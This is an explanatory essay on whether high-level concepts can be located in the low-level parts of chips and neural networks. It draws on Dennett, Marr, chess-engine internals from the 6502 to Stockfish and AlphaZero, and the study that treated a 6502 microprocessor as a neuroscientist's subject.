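# Can high-level concepts be found in the low-level computation of chips and neural networks?

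## What does it mean to find a concept in a machine's parts?

People describe a chess computer in two vocabularies. Chess players use task-level concepts, which come from the description of the task, such as threats, passed pawns, material advantage and the best reply. Engineers speak of components, the low-level parts, such as transistors or artificial neurons, that pass signals to one another. Finding a concept in the parts means giving a mapping between the two vocabularies, a rule that matches states of particular components to values of the concept. Under a very simple mapping, for example, White is five pawns' worth of material ahead whenever a certain group of eight wires carries the binary number 00000101. Hardware engineers look for mappings when they reverse-engineer a chip, and neuroscientists do so when they record from brain cells. Interpretability researchers look for them inside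 neural networks, which are trained rather than written line by line.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, used a chess program to make the difficulty concrete in the essay *Angry Atoms* (2008). The essay asks how a heap of atoms can be angry, hold a grudge and plan revenge if atoms are pictured as little billiard balls that only push on things. Yudkowsky thinks that saying neurons "process information" doesn't answer the question, because it leaves the step from billiard balls to thoughts as mysterious as before. He thinks someone who can write a chess program has made real progress, because nothing in the program's procedure is mysterious. For each possible move, the program computes the opponent's possible replies, then its own responses to those, and so on. It scores the furthest positions it reaches by some local rule, such as counting the pieces.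 Then it traces the scores back to the present position by minimax, which assumes that each side picks what is best for itself, and plays the move with the best score.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed internal chains of cause and effect that mirrored possible sequences of moves, and a way to score the positions at the end of them. No single component had to be about chess, and as Yudkowsky puts it, the computer did not need little chess pieces carved on its transistors.

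But the same programmer cannot picture the step from transistors to chess, because there are too many transistors and too many moves to check. A middle-game position offers about thirty legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) means checking some 800,000 lines of play, each of which takes a great many switching operations. By contrast, anyone can see that a hand consists of fingers, thumb and palm.

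This is a limit on human imagination. Yudkowsky does not claim that nobody could write the mapping down or check it with instruments. One commenter under *Angry Atoms* raised a different worry, that the same algorithm can run on an Intel chip or on a suitable contraption of tinkertoys. If the two have nothing physical in common, the commenter argued, then pointing at the physical parts has not explained very much. Another reader replied that an algorithm is a sequence of steps, and that very different materials can carry out the same steps. The reply seems right, but it makes finding concepts in components harder, because a mapping holds for one particular machine and another machine that plays the same moves may need a different one.

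### The parts

The basic part of a chip is the transistor, an electrical switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors make a logic gate, whose output is a fixed function of its inputs. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Gates in combination can add and compare numbers, and gates whose outputs feed back into their own inputs can store them. A general-purpose computer plays chess because of its program, a list of instructions in memory that determines what the gates do from one moment to the next. The same gate may help to count pawns and, a microsecond later, help to draw a window on the screen.

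An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called the weight of that connection, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for every legal move. Many recent networks are transformers, which also contain attention heads. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each item of its input, such as each square of the board, and an attention head calculates how much information to copy to each square's list from each of the others. One head could copy information about a rook to all the squares on its file.

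A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Most neural networks run as software on ordinary chips, so transistors carry out the computation of each artificial neuron. The neuron is therefore a low-level part only relative to concepts such as "threat".

### Two black boxes

Suppose somebody could follow every part of a machine at every moment. In *Two Black Boxes*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) tells a fable about scientists who can nearly do this.

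A copper wire joins two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Over billions of trials, button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* makes the green one flash. Scientists tap the wire expecting a simple code, perhaps one pulse for red and two for green, but each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. Inside box B they find an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. They can trace any string through a few billion operations to the signal that switches on a light, and they understand every step.

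The scientists still cannot say what the red strings have in common. Box B keeps a copy of each string it receives, so a repeated string almost always takes the machine through different intermediate states, even though the same light comes on at the end. Changing one bit of a string on the wire does not help much either, because the amber light then nearly always comes on, as it does for almost every random string. The only way they find to predict the colour for a new string is to run it, in the box or by hand.

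Then the two programmers who built the boxes arrive. Each has spent years filling a database with true statements about the world. Button *a* makes box A pick a statement that is true according to its database, translate it into English and send it in ASCII, a standard code that turns letters into bits. Button *b* does the same with a false statement. Box B translates the English into its internal language and checks it against its own database. A red light means the sentence is true according to that database, green means it is false, and amber means the string is not a well-formed English sentence. Anyone who knows this can compose strings that turn on the red light, such as the code for "Whales don't fly", without tracing the boxes' operations.

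The scientists could fully explain every single case but not the regularity. In a postscript, Dennett grants that some description of the red strings purely in terms of bit patterns must exist, since the computer works only on bit patterns. He calls it "godforsaken and utterly inscrutable". He claims that only the vocabulary of truth and belief gives a compact description that explains the pattern and lets people produce new instances. Some philosophers in the fable object that "true" is just a label for a very complicated pattern of bits, but they never say which pattern, or how a child can produce examples of it. Dennett sees the same situation outside the realm of meaning, in the sounds that English speakers hear as "r", which would be very hard to specify by their physical properties.

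Compactness can be evidence that somebody has found the right description. In a variation on the fable in the blog post *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, a man predicts the colour of new strings with 95 per cent accuracy, then builds a machine that does nearly as well with thousands of circuits instead of the original machine's millions. The blogger thinks it far more likely that the man found a simpler rule than that he simulated every switch in his head. The case is stronger for the small machine, because it has too few parts to copy the large one.

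The description that solves Dennett's mystery is only approximately correct, as Dennett acknowledges. Some English truths take millions of bits to write out, and some of what the programmers entered as fact later turned out to be wrong. The description "something short, in English, that box B's database counts as true" is more accurate, but the philosophers in the story find exceptions to that as well. A mapping between concepts and parts can also be only approximately correct and still be the best available.

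Dennett also doesn't say where in box B the check for truth takes place. Red and green are properties of strings on the wire, and he names no circuit or memory cell that stands for "true" in the billions of operations that follow. His scientists learn the answer only because the builders tell them. A chip's designers can often explain its parts in the same way, but a trained network has no builder who knows what the weights mean. Dennett's fable is also no evidence about how many real machines are like his boxes, because he made them up to fit the description in terms of truth.

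Researchers now tamper with neural networks in a similar way. The scientists learned little from random changes to the strings, because almost any change wrecks the sentence. They would have learned more from a change based on what the English meant. If they had changed "Houses are bigger than peanuts" to "Houses are smaller than peanuts", the light would have gone from red to green on the first attempt. But to try this, they would have needed to suspect already that the strings were sentences.

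### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the best-known account of what is missing when someone knows only the parts. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He argues that any machine that processes information has to be understood at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and how physical hardware carries out that procedure.

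His example is a cash register. It computes sums, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the order of the goods not to affect the bill and a refund to cancel a purchase. The register's procedure may be to add ordinary decimal numerals, carrying from one column to the next. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure, although the hardware is entirely different.

For a chess engine, the top level is the choice of a move for each position and the reason some moves are better than others. The rules define winning, so the ideal move is the one that guarantees the best result against any defence. Engines can differ widely at the middle level. One may search, examining possible future moves and replies before it chooses, while another may look up the position in a table of memorised ones. The bottom level is the transistors, though other materials would work. Marr mentions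 a working tic-tac-toe computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

The middle level also includes the form in which the engine stores the position. This form makes some facts easier to find than others. A power of ten is easy to recognize in decimal but not in binary, and the reverse is true of a power of two. Similarly, an engine that stores the board as a list of 64 squares can look up what stands on e4 directly, but it has to go through the list to find White's knights.

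Much of what people want to know about a chess machine belongs to this middle level. An opponent who knows that an engine searches only three half-moves deep can set a trap that takes five half-moves to spring. Neither the engine's purpose nor a diagram of its gates reveals that depth. Neural networks show this more clearly. Their makers know what they trained the network to do and the arithmetic of every neuron, but may have no idea which procedure the training produced.

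Marr's three levels are three kinds of question about the same machine. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out that he meant levels of analysis, not levels of organisation, in which a whole stands above its parts, as an adder stands above its gates and a gate above its transistors. Marr's procedure is therefore not a layer of medium-sized parts between the gate and the whole chip. A procedure such as search may or may not correspond to a particular block of hardware, and we can find out only by investigating the machine.

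### Four claims

The claim "This program has the concept of material advantage" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Someone who says a concept is in a machine's parts may mean only that an observer can decode it from them. For example, a separate calculation might use the states of a chess computer's components to recover how far White is ahead in material. This standard is too easy to meet, because the input to any chess program contains the whole position, and a clever enough decoder could work out White's lead from that input before the program has computed anything. Marr's point about numerals suggests a stricter test. If a very simple decoder succeeds on some inner part of the machine but fails on the raw input, then the machine, rather than the decoder, has made the information explicit.

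The claim that a system uses a concept is stronger than the claim that the concept can be decoded from it. A chess engine might keep a running count of material only to display it to the user. The count would be easy to decode, but overwriting it would change the display and leave the engine's moves the same. In an engine that does use the count, a false value should change the choice of move in the direction the concept predicts. Theorists have turned this idea into formal tests of a whole mapping between concepts and parts.

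Even then the experimenter may not know what the count is for. The engine might use it to score the position at the end of each line of play, or to determine when to switch to its endgame rules. Changing the count would change the moves in either case. To say that the concept plays its role in an identified procedure, the experimenter has to know which steps produce the count and how later steps use it. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr made a similar complaint about the neuroscience of his day. He imagined that someone really found a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. The discovery would show that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how the outputs of other cells produce its response. He noted that physiologists had already reported cells that respond to hands, but this had not enabled anyone to program a hand-detector.

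A machine can use a concept that has no single definite location, such as a register or a neuron, though people often assume it must have one. Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program said a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing stored in the program amounted to a rule about bringing out the queen, and the behavior came from the way the rest of the program worked.

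## Where are search and evaluation in a chess engine that people wrote?

A chess engine that people wrote should be the easy case, because its programmers put many of the concepts in by hand and named them. Almost every such engine combines a search with an evaluation, which scores the positions where the search stops.

A tree with four final positions shows how search and evaluation work together. White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation scores the positions after A as +3 and −1, and the positions after B as 0 and +1, where higher numbers are better for White. Black would answer A with the reply that leads to −1 rather than +3, so A is worth −1. Black's best reply to B leads to 0, so B is worth 0 and the engine plays it. Minimax repeats this at every level of a larger tree, taking the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black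 is.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision with less work. Suppose the engine examines B first and finds that it is worth 0. It then turns to A and looks first at the reply scored −1. Black can now hold White to −1 or less after A, and White can already get 0 by playing B, so the other reply to A can't change the decision. The engine therefore never evaluates the +3 position. The method is named after two numbers that the program carries through the tree. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White. The engine abandons a position as soon as beta is no higher than alpha. In the example, alpha is 0 when the engine reaches A, and the first reply lowers beta to −1.

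How many positions the engine can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it had started with A, or had looked at the +3 reply before the −1 reply, it would have had to evaluate all four positions. With *b* moves in every position, an even depth of *d* half-moves and the best possible order, alpha-beta evaluates 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 final positions instead of *b*^*d*. That is three instead of four for the small tree, and 1,799 instead of 810,000 with thirty moves per position and a depth of four half-moves. This is why engines contain a good deal of code for guessing which moves to try first.

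The usual alpha-beta program never holds the whole search tree in memory. It follows one line to its end, backs up a half-move, tries the next move, and so on. At any moment the memory holds the current line and, for each level of it, an alpha, a beta and the best move found so far. Most engines also keep a large table of results for positions they have already examined. The whole tree exists only as a sequence of events over time, so a mapping for "Black's best reply to A" has to name both a memory location and a moment at which to read it.

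### From a material count to the transistors

Material is the simplest thing an engine can evaluate. A program might count it like this:

```
score = 0
for square = 0 to 63:
    score = score + value[board[square]]
```

The `value` table gives 1 for a white pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Black's pieces have the same values but negative, and kings and empty squares are 0. When the loop ends, `score` is White's lead in material.

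A processor cannot run these lines as they stand. A compiler, or a patient programmer, has to translate them into the processor's own instructions. The MOS 6502, an eight-bit processor from 1975 that ran some of the first home chess programs, is simple enough to follow the whole way down. On a 6502 the loop could become:

```
loop: LDY board,X    fetch the code of the piece on square X
      CLC            clear the carry left from earlier sums
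      LDA score      fetch the running total
      ADC value,Y    add the value of that piece
      STA score      store the new total
      INX            go on to the next square
      CPX #64        compare the square number with 64
      BNE loop       if they differ, repeat
```

The names are for human readers, and the final translation drops them. In memory, the ADC line is the one-byte code 01111001 followed by the two-byte address where the table of values begins. The word `score` also becomes an address, such as 240.

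When the processor reaches the ADC line, gates that respond to the code 01111001 connect the running total to one side of a binary adder and the value of the piece to the other. Suppose White is five points ahead so far and the next piece is a white knight, worth three points. The adder receives 00000101 and 00000011 and adds them column by column from the right. In the first column, two 1s make 0 and carry 1. The second and third columns also become 0 and carry 1, and the last carry makes the fourth column 1. The result is 00001000, or eight.

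Each column has its own small circuit, which can be built from nine NAND gates, although chip designers use more efficient arrangements. In the kind of circuit that the 6502 uses, a NAND gate consists of two transistors in a row between the output wire and ground, plus a third that weakly holds the wire at a high voltage. The two in a row both conduct, and pull the wire down to 0, only if both inputs are 1. These transistors are the lowest level of the trace, and nothing about them is specific to knights.

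The same adder also does all the other arithmetic in the loop. The INX instruction uses it to add 1 to the square number. When the loop goes from square 7 to square 8, the adder's output is 00001000, the same pattern that a moment earlier meant White was eight points ahead. The 6502 also uses the adder to compare the square number with 64 and to calculate the memory addresses of the piece, its value and the instruction to jump back to. The adder therefore does at least six additions or subtractions for nearly every square, and only one of them concerns material.

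So no transistor in the adder stands for material. A correct mapping would be "while this program is running, the number at address 240 is White's lead when the loop has passed the last square". The mapping has to specify the program, because a different one may keep a screen coordinate at that address, and the moment, because halfway through the loop the number covers only half the board. A searching engine counts material at the ends of the lines it examines, so the number is usually White's lead in a position that nobody has played. White's lead in the actual game may not be anywhere in memory.

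A modern processor adds more steps to the mapping. It has several adders and sends each addition to whichever is free, and the operating system can move a program's data to other physical memory without changing the program. Serious engines also tend to update the material total after each capture instead of recounting the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a multiplication program in machine language, where there is no obvious way to map the 1s and 0s onto the numbers being multiplied. This is fair for someone who has only the bits, but someone with the source code can ask the compiler for a list of each variable's address and read the values there as binary numbers. The full mapping for a hand-written program is long, but the tools that built the program can supply most of it.

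### Deep Blue's chess chips

Other machines have had chess built into their hardware. Deep Blue came closer than almost any other computer to having a chessboard built into its chips, though *Angry Atoms* notes that its transistors had no chess pieces carved on them.

Deep Blue's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, described the machine in *Deep Blue* (2002). It combined 30 general-purpose computers with 480 chess chips, each with circuits for generating moves, evaluating positions and controlling a search. The move generator was an eight-by-eight array with one circuit for each square. Each circuit stored which piece stood on its square, and it let the signal of a distant rook, bishop or queen through only if the square was empty. A "fast" part of the evaluation added up the pieces' values, adjusted for where they stood, in one clock cycle. A "slow" part scanned the board one file at a time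 for features such as passed pawns, pins and king safety. The chip recognized about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns.

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of one chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so 480 chips could in principle have examined about a billion per second. In the 1997 match against Kasparov, the whole system averaged 126 million per second in searches longer than a minute, according to the 2002 paper.

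On such a chip, a transistor can be specific to a chess concept, unlike the transistors in the 6502's adder. The circuit for e4 handles that square in every position and does nothing else, so if one of its transistors failed, we would expect errors in moves to, from or across e4. A fault in the 6502's adder would disrupt the material count, the loop that performs it and everything else the processor does. This difference matters to anyone who studies a chip by disabling its transistors one at a time.

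Even so, not all of Deep Blue's chess was built into its chips. The circuits determined which patterns a chip could recognize, but the weight given to each pattern was adjustable. Hsu reports that the team changed the weights of positional features between games of the 1997 match. The chips also had an "escape hatch", a connection through which an external reprogrammable circuit could have added features that the designers had forgotten, though the team did not use it in the match. The search was split between software on general-purpose computers, which handled the first levels of the tree, and the chips, which searched the last few half-moves.

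### Regularities that nobody wrote

Dennett's example of a program that tends to bring its queen out early, though no stored rule describes this habit, comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), his review of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. Fodor argued that believing something means having a certain computational relation to a sentence-like representation in one's head. Dennett replied that remarks like the one about the queen describe features that are "in an entirely innocent way, emergent properties" of the program's computations.

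Dennett does not say what made the program behave like this, but one possible cause is an evaluation that gives a small bonus for every square to which a piece can move. At the start of the game the queen cannot move at all. Once White and Black have each advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach four squares, and if it goes to h5 it can reach thirteen from there. An engine with a short search would count this bonus but would not reach the positions several moves later in which Black has brought out knights and pawns while attacking the queen. It would therefore bring its queen out early in game after game. The mobility bonus and the depth limit would together produce this behavior, though neither is a rule about moving the queen early.

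A programmer who wanted to remove the habit would find no line of code to delete. Reducing the bonus or making the program search deeper might work. Another remedy would be to add a penalty for early queen moves. The code that stopped the behaviour would then be the first to contain the concept explicitly.

A better documented case is the horizon effect, which programmers have known since the early 1970s. An engine that searches six half-moves ahead may find that it will lose a bishop on the sixth. If it first gives away a pawn with a threat that its opponent must answer, the loss of the bishop moves to the eighth half-move, beyond the end of the search. The search now shows the loss of a pawn instead of a bishop, so the engine gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop anyway. Nothing in the code expresses a preference for delay, though a spectator might say that the engine refuses to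 face bad news. Anyone who understands fixed-depth minimax can still predict the behaviour and say how to reduce it.

Fodor took Dennett's objection seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw that the program actually operated on a principle about its queen when it chose its moves, rather than just having an inactive belief that might become active some day. The usual reply separates a program's rules from the data they operate on. On this view, any computer must have some rules built in without a written statement of them, but it does need explicit data, and a chess program explicitly represents the board and its pieces.

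This may be enough to protect Fodor's theory, which never required an inner sentence for every rule. But someone looking for concepts in a machine has to treat the early queen differently from material advantage. Somebody wrote material advantage into the program, so it makes sense to ask which memory location holds it. The early queen is neither a written rule nor stored data, but a regularity that results from other parts of the program. To find out which written parts produce it together, one can change them and play more games.

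### Learned evaluations

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the evaluation as well as the search. Stockfish, a free engine and for years one of the strongest in the world, had a particularly detailed evaluation. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) lists its thirteen terms, including material, mobility, king safety, passed pawns, threats and space. Stockfish computed each term separately and added them up. The terms were more subtle than their names suggest. Mobility, for instance, counted only safe squares, and a term called "winnable" scaled down the score in endings that are hard to win, such as those where each side has one bishop and the bishops are on opposite colours. Stockfish also calculated every term once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, and mixed the two according to how much material remained. Programmers could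 tune the numbers automatically, but a person had chosen each concept and named it in the code.

In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could do this job to version 12. Yu Nasu had invented the design, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed), in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* notes that the network slowed the search slightly, but Stockfish still gained about 80 Elo points at once, which corresponds to scoring about 61 per cent against the old version.

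An evaluation inside an alpha-beta search has to be very fast, because the search calls it millions of times a second. The NNUE design gets this speed from its first layer. In the 2020 version, the network's input describes the board twice, once from each side's view. Each view has about 41,000 possible inputs, and each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f5". At most thirty inputs can be active at once in each view, because a position has at most thirty pieces besides the kings. The first layer adds up the weights of the active inputs, which gives 256 sums for each view. If the knight moves from f5 to e3, the engine updates each view's sums by subtracting the 256 weights for the knight on f5 and adding the 256 for the knight on e3, which is much faster than recalculating them. A king move changes every combination in that king's view, so the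 engine has to recalculate that view. The remaining layers are small, with 32 neurons each, and lead to a single score.

The developers trained the first networks to predict the scores that Stockfish's own search had given to millions of positions. The knowledge that people had written as thirteen terms therefore helped shape the weights, but the weights are not labeled with the names of those terms. None of the inputs in 2020 represented a passed pawn or an exposed king. If the network distinguishes such features, it does so through its weights, and researchers have to look for them with other methods.

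For a few years Stockfish could evaluate positions with either hand-written code or a neural network. In version 16.1, released in February 2024, the developers removed the hand-written evaluation, and Stockfish now evaluates positions with neural networks only. The same version added a second, smaller network for positions in which one side is far ahead. To choose between the two networks, the engine still computes material explicitly, using a hand-written count of the pieces. In Stockfish 18, which appeared in 2026, the developers gave the main network additional inputs that record which pieces attack which others, so part of the concept of a threat is again written by hand.

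The network has a path that looks like a material count. Besides passing through all the layers, each input has a weight that contributes almost directly to the output, much like a table of what each piece is worth on each square. Stockfish's diagnostic printout labels this part of the score "material" and the rest "positional". These labels are the developers' interpretation of their design. Training adjusted both parts together to make their sum accurate, without requiring everything about material to stay on the direct path. To calculate the value of a particular knight for the printout, Stockfish removes it from the board, runs the network again and reports the difference, rather than looking up a number.

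### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, gave learned networks a larger role. It learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules as its only chess knowledge. Its network has a policy output, which gives every legal move a probability that roughly reflects how promising the move looks before any search, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that volunteers began in 2018, uses the same design.

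Both engines use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree one position at a time. The program follows moves down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined. It runs the network on that position and adds it to the tree. It then goes back up the line and updates the average value of each move, changing the sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Older programs of this kind estimated the value of a new position by playing random games from it to the end, which is why the method is named after a casino town. AlphaZero uses the network's value output instead.

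On the way down, the program takes the move *a* for which this sum is highest:

Q(*a*) + *c* × P(*a*) × √N / (1 + n(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the move's average value so far, P(*a*) is its probability from the policy output, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(*a*) is the number of those visits that continued with *a*, and *c* controls how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy output rates highly but that have had few visits.

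Suppose *c* is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. One move has a probability of 0.4, an average value of 0.30 and 79 visits. Its bonus is 0.4 × 10 / 80, or 0.05, for a sum of 0.35. Another move has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.20 and 4 visits. Its bonus is 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.20, for a sum of 0.40, so the program tries it next. If two more visits leave its average at 0.20, its bonus falls to about 0.14 and the program returns to the first move. When its time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

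This search rarely visits unpromising moves, whereas alpha-beta proves that some moves can be ignored, as with the +3 reply in the small tree. It averages values instead of taking the minimum or maximum, although the average comes to resemble the minimax score as visits concentrate on the best replies. It also examines far fewer positions. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for the version of Stockfish it played, which still used a hand-written evaluation.

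### What stays explicit

Someone with Leela's source code can stop the engine mid-search and read the search tree. For each move, the tree records a visit count, an average value and a probability from the policy output. These records show which reply the search currently favours, how far it has followed the line and which alternatives it has hardly examined. This makes Leela's search easier to read than Stockfish's alpha-beta search, which keeps only the current line and a table of earlier results. In both engines, people wrote the code that represents the board, generates legal moves and compares lines.

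Both engines now use learned weights to judge positions, including what a passed pawn is worth and how much danger a king is in. AlphaZero and Leela also use them for much of the judgement about which moves to focus on, while Stockfish's search still relies largely on written rules for this. The program stores the results of these judgements as numbers under names such as "value", but the reasons for them are not explicit. A record in Leela's tree may show that a position is worth 0.2 to White, but no other field shows how much of that is due to the pawn on d6.

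In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. Both are easy to find in the material program. The table entry that makes a knight worth 3 is always there, while the number at address 240 depends on the position being examined. If a network has anything comparable, its activations should encode the fact that this position contains a passed pawn, and its weights should encode the general value of passed pawns.

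The written search and the learned evaluation may also be less separate than the source code suggests. The policy output scores moves in a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, before the tree search has examined any of them. A network that does this well might be computing some of the replies internally, in which case search would happen inside the network as well as in the tree in memory.

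## Can experiments on a chip's transistors show what the chip computes?

Tracing a material count down to the 6502's transistors started from the source code. Biologists have to work in the other direction, because nobody has the source code of a cell or a brain. They record the parts, map the connections between them, damage some of them and watch what changes. It is hard to judge how much these methods can reveal about a brain, because nobody knows the right answer in advance, but they can be checked on a microprocessor, since textbooks explain how it works.

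Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, imagined biologists using the methods of their field to find out how a radio works. They sort the components by appearance and damage some of them to see which ones stop the sound. *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?*, a 2025 commentary, describes the typical mistake of concluding that a transistor is the most important component because the radio goes silent without it. The approach also fails with adjustable parts, because a radio can be silent when every component is present and connected but one is out of tune. Lazebnik thought that biology needed a formal language precise enough for clear predictions, and his test of whether someone understood a radio was whether they could fix a broken one.

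### A processor as a laboratory animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried the idea on a real chip, the 6502. Hobbyist engineers in the Visual6502 project had already dissolved the packaging of several 6502s in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wires, partly with software and partly by hand. The resulting netlist, a complete list of the chip's transistors and the connections between them, included 3,510 switching transistors. The engineers had to infer another 1,018 transistors from the rest of the circuit. These hold wires at a high voltage, like the third transistor in the NAND gate described earlier.

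A simulation based on the netlist tracks every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran three Atari games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated them as three behaviours of an animal. They could record every part without noise and alter any transistor, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

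Jonas and Kording did not count the simulation as understanding. Dennett's scientists could also run box B perfectly without knowing what the red strings had in common. Jonas and Kording wanted the description that electrical engineering students learn. In that description, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that connect registers, which store one byte each, to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains the adder from the material count, with its columns, gates and transistors. At each level, an engineer can say how the outputs depend on the inputs. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this hierarchy.

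### Removing transistors one at a time

Neuroscientists have long studied lesions, injuries to particular parts of the brain, to find out what those parts do. To imitate a lesion, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor permanently on, started a game and checked whether the processor got far enough to draw the first frame. They repeated this for every transistor and every game. 1,565 transistors made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped one or two of them. (The paper also gives separate counts, 200 transistors that stopped two games and 186 that stopped one, which add up to one too many.)

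The same transistors run every game, and the games differ only in the programs and data in memory, so these results do not reveal a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording point out that the transistors carry out simple functions, such as those of an adder, that are not specific to any game.

A transistor can still matter to only one game. Suppose it belongs to a gate that helps pass a carry into the last column of the adder. If the transistor is always on, the gate acts as if one of its inputs were always 1. A game will run normally if that input is 1 whenever the result matters, but another game may add different numbers and get a wrong sum. If the sum is a memory address, the processor may fetch the wrong instruction and crash. Damage to the part of the decoder that recognizes a rare instruction would likewise stop only the games that use that instruction.

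The experiment shows whether one kind of fault disrupts the first moments of one program. Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would generalize to other games.

The other two groups are no easier to interpret. A fault in the clock and a fault in the adder can both leave a blank screen, so the 1,560 transistors that stop every program may have very different jobs. Some of the 1,565 whose faults were harmless may do nothing that these programs need. Others may already be on when their state matters, or may cause errors too small to prevent the first frame. Forcing transistors off instead of on might have produced different groups.

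Lesions are more informative when parts of the hardware have fixed jobs, like the circuits for single squares in Deep Blue's chess chips. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying a larger piece of the Atari's hardware, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate one function from another. But they consider locating a function only a first step, because it does not explain how the parts carry it out.

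### Wiring and recordings

Jonas and Kording also tried to sort transistors into types by their connections, as neuroscientists do with neurons. They applied an algorithm from their earlier work to the region around three registers. One group contained transistors that store a bit in time with the clock. Two others mostly contained transistors that turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and a fourth controlled the registers' access to the wires that carry data around the chip. The groups reflect real differences among the transistors, but identifying what each group was required prior knowledge of the chip. A biologist might also have mistaken the groups for different cell types, although the processor has only one physical type of switching transistor.

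Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as if it were a nerve impulse. They then drew tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity varies with some feature of the world. Here the feature was the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel in *Space Invaders*. A few transistors were much more active at particular brightness levels. The paper shows five of them, and Jonas and Kording knew that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that the curves reflect different stages of the game. If a transistor is active during a stage in which the screen happens to be bright, it will seem to be tuned to brightness, whatever its function.

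Correlations between transistors were misleading in another way. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were only very weakly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly to predict how often many of them switched together. A single column of an adder shows how this can happen. Without an incoming carry, its output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, any two of the three values are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. All three can never be 1 at once, although three independent values would all be 1 an eighth of the time. In the processor, the combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlations comes from transistors connected by wires. Neuroscientists have found a similar combination in neurons and often hope that it will show how the neurons interact.

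Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip, the equivalent of the signals in a brain scan, looked surprisingly like brain activity. Different regions had different rhythms, and signal strength fell as frequency rose, roughly as it does in brains. Some researchers take this pattern as a sign that a system keeps itself at the boundary between order and disorder. Nobody designed the 6502 to do that, and Jonas and Kording treat its rhythms as by-products of the computation.

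Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality to look for information flow between five regions of the chip. This method compares two ways of predicting the activity of region Y. One uses only Y's own past, and the other also uses the past of region X. If adding X reduces the error, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The usual measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances, which is zero if X doesn't help. They used a version that also accounts for the other regions.

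The method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits, which record such things as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Donkey Kong* it suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who did not already know the chip could not have told the correct connections from the false one. When a third thing drives two regions, activity in one can predict activity in the other without causing it. For example, an instruction that affects X slightly before Y can make X look like the cause.

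Researchers can at least use the processor to check such methods. For *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), researchers in Kording's group altered single transistors to see which others each one affected. The netlist was not enough, because it lists connections but not their causal direction. The researchers then trained a neural network on one part of the chip and tested whether it could infer causes from recordings of another part.

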